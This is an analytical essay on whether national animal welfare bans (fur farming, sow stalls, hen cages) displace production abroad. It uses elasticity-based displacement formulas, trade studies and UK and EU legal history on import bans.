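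Some scholars of animal law think the territorial principle is out of date. Blattner (2017), in *Can Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Help Overcome Regulatory Gaps of Animal Law?*, argues that trade and outsourcing undermine the idea that animal law stops at the border. She expects international agreements to settle on low and mostly ineffective standards, and proposes that states protect animals abroad by using forms of jurisdiction that international law already recognises. For example, states already punish their own citizens for certain crimes abroad, and could apply the same rule to citizens who hunt trophies overseas. Applied to fur, that rule might cover a British owner of a Polish farm, but it would not obviously cover someone who buys a coat from a Polish owner, so an import ban would still be useful.

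In *Introduction*, the international lawyer Anne Peters (2020) describes an "animal welfare gap" between national laws and a global industry. Peters (2025), in *The International Law of Meat Trade*, adds that competition encourages meat producers to move to countries with lower standards, and tempts legislators not to raise standards at home for fear of losing the industry. If so, a rule that each country looks after its own animals can leave animals with less protection than before when production moves abroad. Her argument is about incentives, not about how many producers actually move.

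### A ban that moves every farm and saves no animal

Suppose a country has ten fur farms that together kill 100,000 mink a year. It bans fur farming and compensates the farmers, who rebuild across the border with the same cages and number of mink. Its shops then import all 100,000 pelts. Gray gave MPs a small real example, an Austrian farmer who took his government's compensation and moved his farm about two miles into the Czech Republic. Paterson said the farmer had also doubled the farm's size. Both were opposing the British ban, and neither named him.

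On the causal ground, the ban has achieved nothing for the mink. It would have done harm if the new farms were crueller or, like the Austrian's, larger. The country is still responsible for as many animals as its purchases keep in production, wherever the farms are. Whether it should stop the imports depends on whether the farmers could sell their pelts to other buyers.

A domestic ban on fur farming has a mixed effect on a country's complicity. The animals are no longer killed there, and its people have gone from running fur farms to buying from them, which may be a lesser wrong. But its shops still sell the pelts, and the compensation it paid its farmers may have helped to fund the new farms abroad. An import ban would end the country's part in the trade, even if other countries bought every pelt.

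If responsibility depends on benefiting from the cruelty, the country may be better off after the ban. Its shoppers still get their coats, and people across the border now live with the smell and the escaped mink. The country has lost the farmers' profits, but it owes the animals no less than it did before.

The ban is, however, a complete success by the standard of public morality that ministers applied in 2000. Mallalieu objected that the British bill would leave no mink better off. Her objection does not weaken the case for a law about what people may do in England, but it greatly weakens the reason Eagle and Steinberg gave, because a mink in a small cage suffers as much abroad as in England.

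## How much production a home ban moves abroad, in theory

If every closed farm reopens across the border, as in the imagined ban on ten fur farms, a production ban saves no animals. Simple economics predicts that not all of the production will move. When farms close, fur becomes slightly scarcer and more expensive, and some buyers go without. The number of animals saved depends on how strongly buyers and foreign farmers react to the higher price.

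### From the ban to the displacement rate

Suppose a small country produces 100,000 pelts a year for a world market of 100 million, about the size that Humane Society International's figures imply. All pelts are alike, many farmers compete to sell them, and buyers everywhere pay the same price. The country then bans fur farming but leaves imports lawful.

At the old price the world is now 100,000 pelts short, so buyers bid the price up. The higher price leads foreign farmers to breed more animals and buyers in every country to buy fewer pelts. The price stops rising when the extra output and the drop in purchases add up to 100,000 pelts.

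Economists measure these responses with elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which farmers raise output when the price rises by 1 per cent, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases, written here as a positive number. If, for illustration, the elasticity is 2 for supply and 0.5 for demand, a price rise of 1 per cent closes a gap between supply and demand equal to 2.5 per cent of the market. The ban opens a gap of 0.1 per cent, so the price has to rise by 0.04 per cent. Foreign farmers then produce 0.08 per cent more, which is 80,000 pelts, and buyers take 0.02 per cent fewer, which is 20,000. The ban therefore saves 20,000 animals a year, and the displacement rate is 80 per cent.

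The general formula follows from the same steps. Call the supply elasticity s, the demand elasticity d and the percentage price rise g. Farmers add s × g per cent to the market and buyers give up d × g per cent, so together they close a gap of (s + d) × g. The farmers' share of that gap is the displacement rate, and g cancels out:

displacement rate = s ÷ (s + d)

The rate is the same for a ban on 10,000 pelts as for a ban on 100,000, as long as both are small compared with the world market.

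No shopper would notice a price rise of 0.04 per cent. The textbook chapter *Trade Policy Effects with Perfectly Competitive Markets* calls a country large if changes in its trade affect the price in the rest of the world, and economists usually treat the world price facing a small country as fixed. If the price were exactly fixed, no buyer would cut back and foreign farmers would replace every pelt. Assuming a fixed price barely affects the accuracy of a price forecast, but it would leave out the 20,000 animals saved in this example.

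Energy economists call the same effect leakage. The Ivey Energy Centre explains that if a government leaves a deposit of fuel in the ground, higher prices make other deposits worth extracting, which offsets part of the reduction in extraction. It adds that nobody can observe leakage directly, because measuring it means estimating what would have happened without the policy.

### Substitutes and time

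Buyers give up a product more readily when they have a good alternative. If shoppers came to see fake fur as nearly as good as mink, the demand elasticity might rise from 0.5 to 2, and the displacement rate would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. But the displacement rate does not count animals killed for substitutes, and a shopper who replaces mink with rabbit fur, or pork with chicken, may increase the total number killed.

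Eggs have few good substitutes, so demand for them responds little to price. In *The distributional implications of higher farm animal welfare in New Zealand*, the economist Kathryn Bicknell (2011) modelled a ban on cages for the country's hens and assumed a demand elasticity of 0.3 in the shops. That becomes 0.21 at the farm gate, because the farmer's price is only part of what the shopper pays. She assumed a long-run supply elasticity of 3 and cited an Australian estimate of 0.7 for the short run. If eggs moved freely between countries and foreign farmers responded in the same way, these figures would imply a displacement rate of 77 per cent at first and 93 per cent later. Foreign farmers need time to build sheds and raise more hens, so a study done a year after a ban could miss much of its effect.

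### Why a sale ban does more

A sale ban reduces demand. Suppose a country that buys 2 million pelts a year forbids their sale. At the old price, world supply now exceeds demand by 2 million pelts, so the price falls. Some foreign producers leave the market, and some buyers elsewhere purchase more because the product is cheaper. Lorraine Mitchell, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, describes both responses in *Changing Structure of Global Food Consumption and Trade*, published by the department's Economic Research Service. With the same elasticities as before, the price falls by 0.8 per cent, farmers cut output by 1.6 million pelts, and buyers elsewhere take the remaining 400,000.

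World output therefore falls by 20 pelts for every 100 a country stops producing, and by 80 for every 100 it stops buying. The more readily farmers adjust their output to price, the less a production ban reduces world output and the more a sale ban does. If supply and demand were equally elastic, the two bans would cut output equally per pelt. A production ban would cut it more only if buyers responded to price more than farmers did.

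The gap between the two bans is wider for Britain, because it imported far more fur than it had ever farmed. In this example, a sale ban would spare 80 times as many animals as the production ban. In a country with no fur farms, an import ban would have almost the same effect as a sale ban.

The two bans also work well together. If a country produces and buys 100,000 pelts a year, a production ban alone saves 20,000 animals and a sale ban alone saves 80,000. Together they remove equal amounts of supply and demand, so the world price doesn't change and nobody abroad has a reason to farm or buy more. This supports Gould's preference for regulating production and imports together.

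### When a ban can increase total harm

So far every animal has counted equally. If animals suffer more on foreign farms, a ban can reduce the number of animals farmed and still increase their total suffering. At a displacement rate of 80 per cent, 80 animals abroad replace every 100 at home. Total suffering then rises if each of the 80 suffers more than 1.25 times (100 ÷ 80) as much as an animal on the farms that closed. The break-even ratio is 1 divided by the displacement rate.

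| Illustration | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Displacement rate | Break-even harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur, few substitutes | 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 1.25 |
| Fur, good substitutes | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| Eggs, short run | 0.7 | 0.21 | 77% | 1.3 |
| Eggs, long run | 3 | 0.21 | 93% | 1.07 |

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2024) make a similar adjustment for oil and gas. Using data on 586 fields, they estimate how limits on production affect global emissions, accounting for extra output elsewhere and the greenhouse gases each source emits. Suffering is much harder to measure than emissions, so for animals the ratio mainly shows how much conditions would have to differ to change the result.

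Differences in welfare conditions between countries probably matter little for fur. If foreign mink live in the same wire cages as the mink on the closed farms, the ratio of harm per animal abroad to harm per animal at home is about 1, and a ban reduces harm as long as less than 100 per cent of the lost production moves abroad.

It matters more for rules that raise standards, because the governments that pass them often already had stricter rules than their competitors. *High animal welfare standards in the EU and international trade* (Grethe, 2007) reports that the European Union then required 550 square centimetres of cage for each laying hen, compared with 350 in the United States and 310 in Brazil, China, Japan and Russia. A hen in Brazil would therefore have over 40 per cent less space than one in the European Union. It is easy to believe that she would suffer over 7 per cent more (a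 ratio above 1.07), though not necessarily 40 per cent more.

But a higher standard also helps the animals that stay in the country. Suppose there are 100,000 hens, each suffering one unit a year. A new rule cuts each hen's suffering by a fifth but raises costs, and farms with 20,000 of the hens close. Suffering at home falls from 100,000 units to 64,000, while 16,000 more hens live abroad. Each of those would have to suffer 2.25 units to cancel the gain. If farms with 80,000 hens closed instead, and 64,000 more hens lived abroad, 1.31 units each would be enough. The rule is therefore most likely to increase total suffering when most of the industry leaves.

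Countries with weaker welfare laws do not always have worse farms. Grethe points out that Brazilian farmers typically kept 12 to 15 meat chickens per square metre in open sheds, while German farmers kept about 20 in closed ones. Moving German production to Brazil might have left the birds better off.

### Open and closed markets

A new standard closes fewer farms if farmers can charge more for what they produce. In *Economic Considerations of Animal Welfare Policy*, Bicknell (2010) used a simple market model to show that a standard's effects on people and animals depend critically on whether the home market is open to foreign competition. Her example was the housing of sows in New Zealand, a small country that imports more pork than it exports. Its farmers face the competition from imports that Matheny and Leahy described, so they bear the cost of better housing without sharing it with the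 consumers whose concern led to the rule. Bicknell asks whether that would justify helping the farmers.

Eggs are the opposite case in her work, because New Zealand restricts egg imports for sanitary reasons. She estimated that if moving hens from cages to barns raised costs by 25 per cent, the farm price would rise by 23.4 per cent and sales would fall by only 4.9 per cent. Shoppers would pay nearly all the extra cost, and almost all the hens would move into barns.

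Suppose instead that imports kept the price of eggs from rising. With the same supply elasticity of 3, a 25 per cent cost increase would cut home output by about 75 per cent. Most eggs would then come from abroad, perhaps from caged hens. Real markets fall between these extremes, since eggs are costly to ship and some shoppers prefer local ones. Depending on how strongly imports compete, the same rule could improve the lives of most of a country's hens or drive most of its egg farmers out of business.

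### Grethe on low-welfare havens

Harald Grethe, an agricultural economist then at Humboldt University in Berlin, applied this reasoning to the European Union in *Low Animal Welfare Havens, Will they Be a Problem* (2004) and developed it in his 2007 paper. He adapted the older idea of a pollution haven, a country that attracts dirty industries because its environmental rules are lax. Researchers had found little evidence that environmental rules moved industries. For farming, Grethe attributed this to the modest cost of complying, and he expected some animal welfare rules to cost more.

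For pigs, he estimated that meeting even the stricter national rules cost no more than 6 per cent of production costs. For meat chickens, more space and slower growth might add 10 per cent. For eggs, replacing bare cages with larger ones that had nests and perches might add up to 20 per cent, although one of the studies he cited found no significant difference in cost. Egg and chicken farms also need little land of their own and are often large businesses, which makes them easier to move than cattle-grazing farms.

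Tariffs limited the risk that production would move abroad. In 2004 Grethe put the EU's tariffs on eggs and chicken at 30 to 40 per cent of the price, more than the extra cost of better welfare. But the EU was already importing chicken at the full tariff, so any fall in home production would increase imports. Importers could also bring in a fixed quantity of eggs at a lower tariff and were using little of that quota. Higher costs at home would encourage them to use the rest.

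Grethe then compared ways of stopping production from moving.

**International agreements** would make foreign farmers bear the same costs. He thought that countries with very different incomes and cultures would not agree on standards as high as the EU's. Even the Council of Europe, whose members were mostly similar, had settled for general principles in 1976. An agreement among a few countries could also help farmers outside it, because their costs would stay lower.

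**Labelling** lets shoppers pay more for better treatment, but few did. The British label Freedom Food had about 1 per cent of the market for chicken and pork, though it had 25 per cent for eggs sold in their shells. German households bought only about 40 per cent of the country's eggs as shell eggs, and firms buying liquid or powdered egg cared little how the hens lived. Mitchell notes that even a shopper who cares about all hens may buy the cheap eggs, because he pays all the extra cost while everyone who cares about hens shares the benefit. Grethe expected a compulsory warning on low-welfare imports to work better, but thought it would break trade rules.

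**Payments to producers** would keep farms open if they covered the extra cost. Grethe estimated that payments for eggs and poultry would total about €1.9 billion a year, assuming that costs rose by 10 per cent. The payments would be unfair to foreign farmers who met the same standards without help. They would also hold prices below the cost of production, so people would buy more eggs and meat than if they paid the full cost. Payments cannot keep a banned industry such as fur farming open, since no improvement in the cages would make it lawful.

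**Tariffs** on goods that fell short of the EU's standards would avoid both drawbacks of payments, so Grethe tended to prefer them. Foreign farmers who met the standards would be exempt, and shoppers would pay the full cost of better welfare. But officials would have to inspect farms abroad and decide which systems were equivalent. Grethe doubted that experts could agree, for example, on whether a hen is better off with 30 per cent more floor space but no nest, perch or litter. Home producers would also lobby for high tariffs and strict tests. The inspections might be affordable, since certifying organic imports usually cost less than 1 per cent of their value.

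Grethe accepted that an import ban would stop relocation, but he called this option mainly theoretical because it would probably break World Trade Organization rules. That view predates the 2014 seal case. Offor's *Animals and the Impact of Trade (Law and Policy)* describes a gradual shift towards giving governments more room to restrict trade on animal welfare grounds. Grethe also worried that an import ban might protect home farmers more than their extra costs justified. That risk does not apply to fur in Britain.

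Grethe thought accepting some relocation was worth considering, alongside agreements and better labels, because tariffs would be so hard to administer and negotiate. How sensible that is depends on how much production would move, which he could not say. The few studies he found treated all eggs as identical, as the displacement formula does.

### What the formula leaves out

**Sunk investment.** Farmers who have already paid for their sheds will keep using them as long as the price covers feed and labour. If foreign farmers have empty cages, they can replace lost production quickly and cheaply. Foreign fur farmers plausibly have empty cages, given the 85 per cent fall in world production that Jones described. If foreign farmers would have to build new farms in a shrinking market, many may decide not to.

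**Firms that relocate.** In the formula, foreign output grows only because the price has risen. A farmer who moves abroad with his money and skills adds to foreign output directly. If every closed farm reopened abroad at the same size and no foreign farmer cut back, the price would not rise and displacement would reach 100 per cent. Displacement would exceed 100 per cent if the new farms were larger than the old ones, as the Austrian mink farmer's reportedly was.

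**Changing tastes.** The public learns from a ban that lawmakers think a practice is cruel, and some people may stop buying the product. In the fur example, a very small drop in demand would cancel the displacement. If the ban and its publicity put off buyers of 100,000 pelts, or 0.1 per cent of the world market, foreign farmers would cut output by 80,000, the same amount they had added. Demand could also rise if shoppers assumed that the ban had dealt with the problem and felt less guilty about buying fur.

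If a country that produced 1 million pelts copied the ban, world output would fall by another 200,000, ten times the reduction from the first country's law. But the fear of losing an industry, which Peters described, can stop other governments from passing a ban even if few farms would leave. Grethe noted that opponents of stricter animal welfare laws often relied on the threat of foreign competition.

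## What happened to pigs, hens and fur farms after national bans

Testing opponents' prediction that a ban will make farms leave the country requires a law with a clear date, production and trade figures from before and after it, and a period in which little else changed. None of the best-known cases meets all these conditions. British pig farming shrank after a ban but had many other problems, studies of hens cover few countries, and fur farming has collapsed both in countries with bans and in countries without them.

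### Britain's ban on sow stalls

Regulations made in 1991 stopped British farmers from installing new stalls for pregnant sows and gave them until the end of 1998 to stop using existing ones. Farmers then had to keep sows in groups, though they were allowed to use crates while sows gave birth and nursed their piglets. Shops could still buy bacon from Danish or Dutch farms that used stalls.

The UK pig industry then shrank. It had nearly 800,000 breeding sows in 1998 and a little over 400,000 by 2010. Pig meat output fell by about a third, from roughly 1.1 million tonnes a year. People did not eat much less pork, so imports made up most of the difference, and the share of its pig meat that Britain produced itself fell from about four-fifths to about half.

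That explains why Matheny and Leahy chose British pork as their main example of a welfare law that moves farming abroad. But the figures only show that foreign pigs replaced British ones, and the ban was one of several reasons why British farmers gave up pig farming. The pound rose by about a quarter against the German mark between 1996 and 1998, which made imported pork much cheaper. Pig prices then slumped across Europe. After the BSE crisis in cattle, the government banned meat and bone meal from animal feed, and slaughterhouses had to pay to dispose of waste they had once sold. Swine fever broke out in 2000 and foot-and-mouth disease in 2001. Feed prices jumped in 2007 and 2008.

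Matheny and Leahy estimate that keeping sows in groups adds up to 3 per cent to costs, so the rise in the pound was a far bigger shock than the ban's effect on running costs. The cost of rebuilding may have mattered more than running costs. Farmers with stalls had to convert or replace their sheds by a deadline that fell in the middle of the price slump, when they had little cash. Those close to retirement might sensibly have closed instead. The ban probably determined when some farms closed, and forced out others that would otherwise have survived the slump. But it is unlikely to have caused most of the decline, which continued for years after the deadline.

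Farmers knew about the deadline more than seven years ahead, so some may have left the business early. A comparison of 1998 with 2000 would miss them.

### The Swedish study of pork trade

Comparing many countries at once can avoid these problems. In *The impact of animal welfare regulations on pork trade* (2025), Ferguson, Wallenbeck and colleagues examined the pork that 13 European countries sold to each other between 1991 and 2020. The lead author is an economist at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences. Ferguson and colleagues (2024) is an earlier version with fewer statistical tests, so the two papers count as one study.

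The researchers scored each country on six subjects: housing for pregnant sows, housing for nursing sows, housing for pigs being fattened, weaning age, tail docking, and nesting material for sows. A country got one point for each subject on which its rules went well beyond the EU minimum that year. Four countries scored a point for housing pregnant sows: Sweden (since 1988), the UK (1999), the Netherlands (2013) and Austria (2018). The EU required group housing from 2013, but only from four weeks after mating, so British farmers still faced a stricter rule than their competitors.

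The researchers then tested the link between the scores and trade in three main ways. The first compares trade between the same two countries over time, allowing for national income, EU membership, pig diseases and environmental law. In this test, each extra point goes with a 24 per cent fall in the value of a country's pork exports.

Such a link could run backwards, since a country that exports little pork has less to lose from strict rules. The second test therefore uses a 1990 survey of membership in animal rights organisations. Membership in 1990 might lead to stricter laws later, but later trade cannot have caused it. On this test, each extra point cut exports over 29 years to 78 per cent below what they would otherwise have been. The test fits Britain poorly, though, because only 1.9 per cent of Britons said they were members, yet Britain banned stalls early. Belgium had the second-highest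 membership but never went beyond the EU minimum.

The third test tracks trade in the years around each rule change. Exports were down by as much as 49 per cent four years after the change, then partly recovered. Imports rose from the fourth year, by as much as 91 per cent.

The researchers conclude that strict rules reduce exports but have no reliable effect on imports. Almost all the import estimates are positive, but they are too uncertain to show an increase or to rule one out. The brackets in the table give 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors. The last row comes from an older report by the AgriFood Economics Centre, a Swedish research institute.

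| Test | Change in exports | Change in imports |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson and colleagues, pairs of countries over time | −24% (−33 to −14) | +10% (−3 to +24) |
| Ferguson and colleagues, survey of membership | −78% (−90 to −55) | +60% (−36 to +300) |
| Ferguson and colleagues, years around a change, at the peak | −49% | +91% |
| Andersson, ban on sow stalls | −4% (−69 to +200) | +88% (−43 to +520) |

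For Britain, the import figure matters most, because the country imported an average of $2.7 billion of pork a year from the other 12 countries over the period and exported only $339 million to them. A 10 per cent rise in those imports would be worth about $270 million a year, more than three times the value of a 24 per cent fall in the exports.

Stricter rules on pregnant sows, taken alone, are associated with a fall of about 40 per cent in exports and, in the third test, with a rise in imports within three years. But Sweden's rule predates the data and Austria's came only two years before the data end, so the evidence comes mostly from Britain and the Netherlands, and the British evidence coincides with the strong pound.

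Ferguson and colleagues did not control for exchange rates, but they also compared pork with chicken or beef traded between the same two countries in the same year. A strong pound should make all three meats cheaper to import, so any change peculiar to pork must have another cause. Pork exports still fell by about 21 per cent for each extra point. Pork imports rose by about 13 per cent compared with chicken, but did not rise compared with beef. The loss of exports therefore seems real, while the effect on imports depends on which meat pork is compared with.

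The researchers say their import results show that strict rules do not always shift farming to low-welfare havens, perhaps because shoppers prefer pork from their own country. But import figures capture only part of the displacement, because a law can also move production abroad by reducing exports. If a Swedish farmer loses a German customer to a Danish farmer, some pig farming has moved from Sweden to Denmark, even though Sweden imports no more pork than before.

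The study measures trade rather than herds, so it doesn't show how many pigs moved. The researchers left out sales within each country because the data on pork production had too many gaps. Their scores give cheap and expensive rules the same weight. The scores also measure how far a country goes beyond the EU minimum, so they can't show the effect of the minimum itself. In 2020 the 13 countries got less than 1 per cent of their pork imports from the rest of the world but sent 42 per cent of their pork exports there. If EU-wide rules have moved pig farming out of Europe, the loss is more likely to show up in those exports than in imports.

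### Why an earlier report found so little

However, *Societal Concerns* (Andersson, 2011), a review of earlier research written for the AgriFood Economics Centre, found that EU welfare rules had only minor effects on farmers' ability to compete. Feed costs explained much more of the difference between European and foreign farms, followed by housing and labour. Andersson thought the coming ban on bare cages for hens might be an exception. Europe's farmers were doing reasonably well at the time, but tariffs and farm subsidies protected them.

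Andersson also tested how three kinds of rule affected trade among 14 EU countries from 1995 to 2007. She found no significant effect on imports of pork, chicken or eggs. A ban on sow stalls had no significant effect on pork exports either, which seems to contradict the later study.

The contradiction mostly disappears when one looks at which countries supply the evidence. Only Sweden and the UK had banned stalls by 2007, and Sweden did so in 1994, before the data start. Andersson's method controls for permanent differences between countries, so it cannot separate the effect of Sweden's ban from Sweden's other lasting characteristics. The pork result therefore comes almost entirely from Britain after 1999, a complicated period. Evidence from a single country can settle little. In the table, Andersson's estimate for exports is close to zero, but its interval easily includes the 40 per cent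 fall that the later study found for the same kind of rule. She warned that the results might be unreliable because so few countries had acted early.

The later study had 17 more years of data and covered more changes in the law. It probably found an effect because it could detect smaller ones.

### Hens and bare cages

In 1999 the EU gave egg farmers until 1 January 2012 to get rid of bare cages. They could move their hens into barns or into larger cages with nests and perches. Some countries acted sooner, including Sweden, where a ban took effect in 2004.

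Andersson's results for eggs depend on Sweden alone, over a few years. Using her preferred method, she finds that egg exports fell by about 73 per cent and imports did not change significantly. Using a simpler method, which leaves out pairs of countries that traded no eggs, she finds no significant effect on either. She suggests that Swedish shoppers were willing to pay a little more for eggs from uncaged hens, while foreign shoppers did not know or care how Swedish hens lived.

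Her figures cover only shell eggs. Liquid and powdered egg goes to food manufacturers, who, as Grethe noted, care little about how the hens lived. If eggs from caged hens replaced Swedish ones, they probably did so in this market.

Shon Ferguson also studied European cage bans in a solo 2023 paper. He and his colleagues report that he did not detect a significant effect on egg imports. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that cage bans drew in many eggs from other EU countries. They do not show what happened to trade with countries outside the EU, where producers could keep their existing cages.

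Britain's recent rise in egg imports should be interpreted cautiously. According to The Economist's *Britain’s reliance on Ukrainian eggs is ruffling feathers* (2026), egg imports have doubled since 2021, and about one in nine eggs on British shelves now comes from abroad, up from roughly one in 30 in 2022. The share more than tripled while imports only doubled, which suggests that the two figures count different things. Most of the eggs imported last year came from Ukraine, where many hens still live in the kind of cage that Britain has banned.

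This surge began nine years after the cage ban took effect, so the ban did not cause it. Bird flu culls cut England's laying flock by 10 per cent, and the war in Ukraine raised feed and electricity costs. The average Briton also ate 209 eggs last year, 45 more than in 2005. Britain had also dropped its tariffs on Ukrainian goods after the invasion.

The import gap still matters here, because importers could respond to the shortage with cheap caged eggs that British farmers were not allowed to produce. A ban may move very little production abroad in its first few years but still leave the market open to low-welfare imports whenever something else disrupts domestic supply. Studies that end soon after a ban will miss this effect.

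### Chicken, where campaigners blocked the farms

British chicken imports nearly doubled between 2012 and 2022, but no new welfare law set off the rise. Gould links it to local campaigns that stop new farms from getting planning permission, though demand also rose by 24 per cent.

Imports can double without British farmers producing any less. To use invented numbers, suppose people in Britain ate 100 chickens in 2012, 20 of them imported, and 124 in 2022, 40 of them imported. British farms would have supplied 84 chickens, up from 80, but imports would have met most of the extra demand.

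Some growers agree with Gould about the cause, though they regret it for other reasons. Charles Bourns, who rears chickens in Gloucestershire, blames campaigners, planning rules, politicians and the market for Britain's falling self-sufficiency, and says the country now buys £1.5 billion worth of poultry from Poland. In another column he attributes rising imports to Brexit, a shortage of workers, covid and probably price, all of which could raise imports even if no planning application were refused.

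Even if blocked farms explain much of the rise, they are poor evidence about welfare laws. A planning refusal stops one new building, which the company may be able to put elsewhere in Britain. It does not raise costs or improve conditions on existing farms. A law on how chickens are kept does both on every farm, and the better conditions for birds that remain in Britain have to be weighed against any production that moves abroad. The chicken figures show that foreign farmers will readily serve British customers when British supply falls short, but not how far a stricter law would reduce that supply.

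Andersson's report has a closer test. In 2003, Denmark limited how densely farmers could stock meat chickens. Sweden's limit dates from 1989, so her chicken results depend mainly on the Danish one. Using her preferred method, she found that exports fell by about 65 per cent, though this result is only weakly significant. She found no significant change in imports. The fall in exports is surprisingly large for a rule that she expected to add little to costs, and she thought strong competition in the chicken market might explain it.

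### Fur output in five countries

Bans on fur farming are more common and go further than bans on stalls or cages. Fur Free Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, lists 18 of the 27 EU states as having a full ban. If production moves easily, it should have grown in countries without a ban.

| Country | Law on fur farming | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Ban passed in 2012, in force from 2021 | One of the EU's four largest producers in 2018, none now |
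| Denmark | No general ban; mink farming suspended from 2020 to the end of 2022 | Killed 17 million mink in 2020; few farms since |
| Poland | Ban passed in 2025, with years for farms to close | The EU's largest producer by 2025 |
| Finland | No ban | 1,015 farms in 2017, 430 in 2024 |
| China | No ban | 87 million pelts in 2014, 22 million in 2022, 10 million in 2023 |

The Chinese figures come from Humane Society International and the Finnish ones from an opinion article in The Brussels Times by a Finnish writer. Both the organisation and the writer want fur farming to end, but neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate how fast it is ending by itself.

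China's fur output fell by 89 per cent in nine years, even though its farms, garment factories and lack of a ban made it the most likely destination for farmers leaving Europe. Finland also had no ban and lost more than half its fur farms in seven years. Bird flu caused part of the Finnish decline, with culls of 500,000 animals on 72 farms in 2023 and 2024.

Denmark's fur farming losses were the largest in Europe, but they were not caused by a welfare law. In November 2020 the government ordered the killing of all farmed mink after the coronavirus had spread from mink to people. Few farmers returned when the suspension of mink farming ended.

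The Dutch case is closer to an ordinary ban. Parliament decided in 2012 that mink farming must end by 2024, and the government brought the date forward after outbreaks on dozens of farms. Dutch farmers therefore had years to plan a move, and Poland was the obvious place to go. Polish output grew fast in the years around the Dutch vote, and Dutch owners have run large mink farms there. But record pelt prices in 2013 gave farmers nearly everywhere good reason to expand, and some of the Dutch-owned farms were older than the ban.

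Export figures are an unreliable substitute for animal counts. *Economic Decline and Ecological Impact* (Bozzola and Hamdan, 2025) reports that Denmark and Finland still led the world in raw pelt exports in 2023, when Denmark had hardly any mink. Danish exports probably included stored pelts and pelts from other countries, since Copenhagen had the world's largest fur auction.

### Carpenter's report and the fall in demand

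Griffin Carpenter, an environmental economist, published *A full-cost account of the EU fur industry* in October 2025. Four animal protection groups contributed to it, including Fur Free Alliance and Humane World for Animals, according to PETBOOK. Carpenter found that over about ten years the number of EU fur farms fell by 73 per cent and the number of pelts by 86 per cent. Output in 2024 was 6.3 million pelts, according to Wild beim Wild (2025), a Swiss campaign site. Together with the 86 per cent fall, that figure implies output of about 45 million a decade earlier.

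Humane Society International put EU fur production in 2018 at nearly 38 million animals, almost all of them mink. That means about four-fifths of the decline happened in the six years after 2018, which included the Danish cull, the pandemic and the sanctions on Russia, previously one of the largest fur markets.

Prices help to show whether bans or a loss of buyers drove the decline. A ban reduces supply, so it should raise the price, whereas a loss of buyers lowers both output and price. Carpenter found that the value of EU pelt sales fell by 92 per cent, more than the number of pelts did, so the average pelt sold for about 43 per cent less than ten years before. The loss of buyers must have outweighed the combined effect of bans, culls and closures on supply.

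Carpenter writes in *The fuzzy economics of fur farming*, an article in The Brussels Times, that a mink pelt costs about €36 to produce and sells for about €28. Few farmers would build new sheds abroad at that price. Bozzola and Hamdan reach a similar view from trade data. The value of raw pelt imports worldwide fell from about €3.3 billion in 2014 to €947 million in 2023, and exports from outside Europe did not rise in proportion to Europe's decline. They point to fashion houses that have given up fur and to better artificial fur.

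Fur bans may shift some production abroad even when foreign output is falling steeply, because that output might have fallen faster without the bans.

Suppose a country that produced 5 million pelts banned fur farming in 2014. If its output would otherwise have fallen at the same rate as the rest of the EU's, it would have produced only 700,000 pelts in 2024. If 80 per cent of that moved abroad, as in the earlier example, foreign farmers would produce 560,000 more pelts than without the ban. Over the same ten years, output in China and the EU fell by more than 100 million pelts. The extra pelts would slow that decline too slightly to be noticeable in the totals.

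By the same calculation, the ban spared only 140,000 animals a year by 2024, although it had closed farms that produced 5 million pelts. Carpenter expected the EU bans then taking effect to cut output by a further 15 to 20 per cent, or about 1 million pelts. His forecast predates Poland's ban, which should end far more production if the Polish industry lasts until its farms have to close.

### Fur farmers who moved

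Evidence that individual farms moved abroad would avoid the problem of falling totals, but there is little of it. The clearest example is the Austrian mink farmer who moved to the Czech Republic, and the only evidence of his move is what two MPs told the Commons. Bulgaria's ban shows that politicians feared farms would relocate, but it doesn't show that any had.

No British mink farmer appears to have rebuilt abroad after the Act of 2000. Few could have, since there were only 13 farms and they had no right to export breeding stock. Foreign farmers could still have bred more mink to replace the British pelts, but the increase would be too small to see in world figures. Britain stopped producing at most 100,000 pelts a year. Owen Paterson put world production at 25 million skins when Parliament debated the Act, and by 2014 China and the EU alone produced about 130 million pelts. Even if foreign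 farmers replaced every British pelt, that would explain only about a thousandth of the growth.

### Data that could separate a ban from other causes

The best evidence of displacement is for pork, mainly through lost exports. The egg and chicken studies also suggest displacement, but each relies on a single country. Fur figures cannot show whether displacement happened, because demand changed too much.

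The evidence on British pigs lacks a comparison between farms within Britain that used sow stalls and those that did not. Many farmers already kept their sows in groups or outdoors before 1999. They faced the same strong pound, feed prices and diseases as farmers who used stalls, but did not have to rebuild. If farms with stalls closed much faster between 1997 and 2001, the difference would be a fair measure of the ban's effect. Farm census returns might allow this comparison if they could be matched to records of how each farm housed its sows.

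For eggs, researchers need data on trade in liquid and powdered egg as well as shell eggs, and on how many hens each supplying country has and how those hens live. Trade figures alone cannot show whether an imported egg came from a caged hen.

For fur, company registers and compensation records could show whether farmers who took money to close later opened farms elsewhere. Yearly output by country would also help, especially for 2021 and 2022, because the Danish cull suddenly removed millions of mink for reasons unrelated to demand. The International Fur Federation said at the time that prices in Asia had risen by as much as 30 per cent. If farmers in Poland, Finland or China bred more mink the next season, the increase would give the first direct estimate of how readily fur production moves between countries.

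## Britain's attempts to stop fur and foie gras imports

Parliament banned fur farming in 2000 and the force-feeding used to make foie gras in 2006, but it has never stopped imports of either product. European law prevented an import ban until the end of 2020. Ministers were free to introduce one after that but did not, and in November 2026 they accepted an agreement with the European Union (EU) that rules out a ban on EU foie gras and may rule out one on EU fur.

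### What European law allowed

The treaty limits that ministers faced in 2000 applied even more directly to import bans. The main rule, now Article 34 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, forbids restrictions on imports from other member states and measures with an equivalent effect. A sale ban that kept out foreign goods could therefore break it too. The exceptions, now in Article 36, include measures to protect public morality or the health and life of animals, as long as they are not disguised restrictions on trade.

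The European Court interpreted these exceptions narrowly in animal welfare cases. Britain banned veal crates, narrow stalls for calves, in 1990, and campaigners then asked ministers to stop exports of calves to countries that still used the crates. In 1998 the Court held that Article 36 did not permit such an export ban, because the EU had already agreed common rules for calves that still allowed the crates. The EU had no comparably detailed rules for mink or foxes, so the judgment would not have settled a case about fur.

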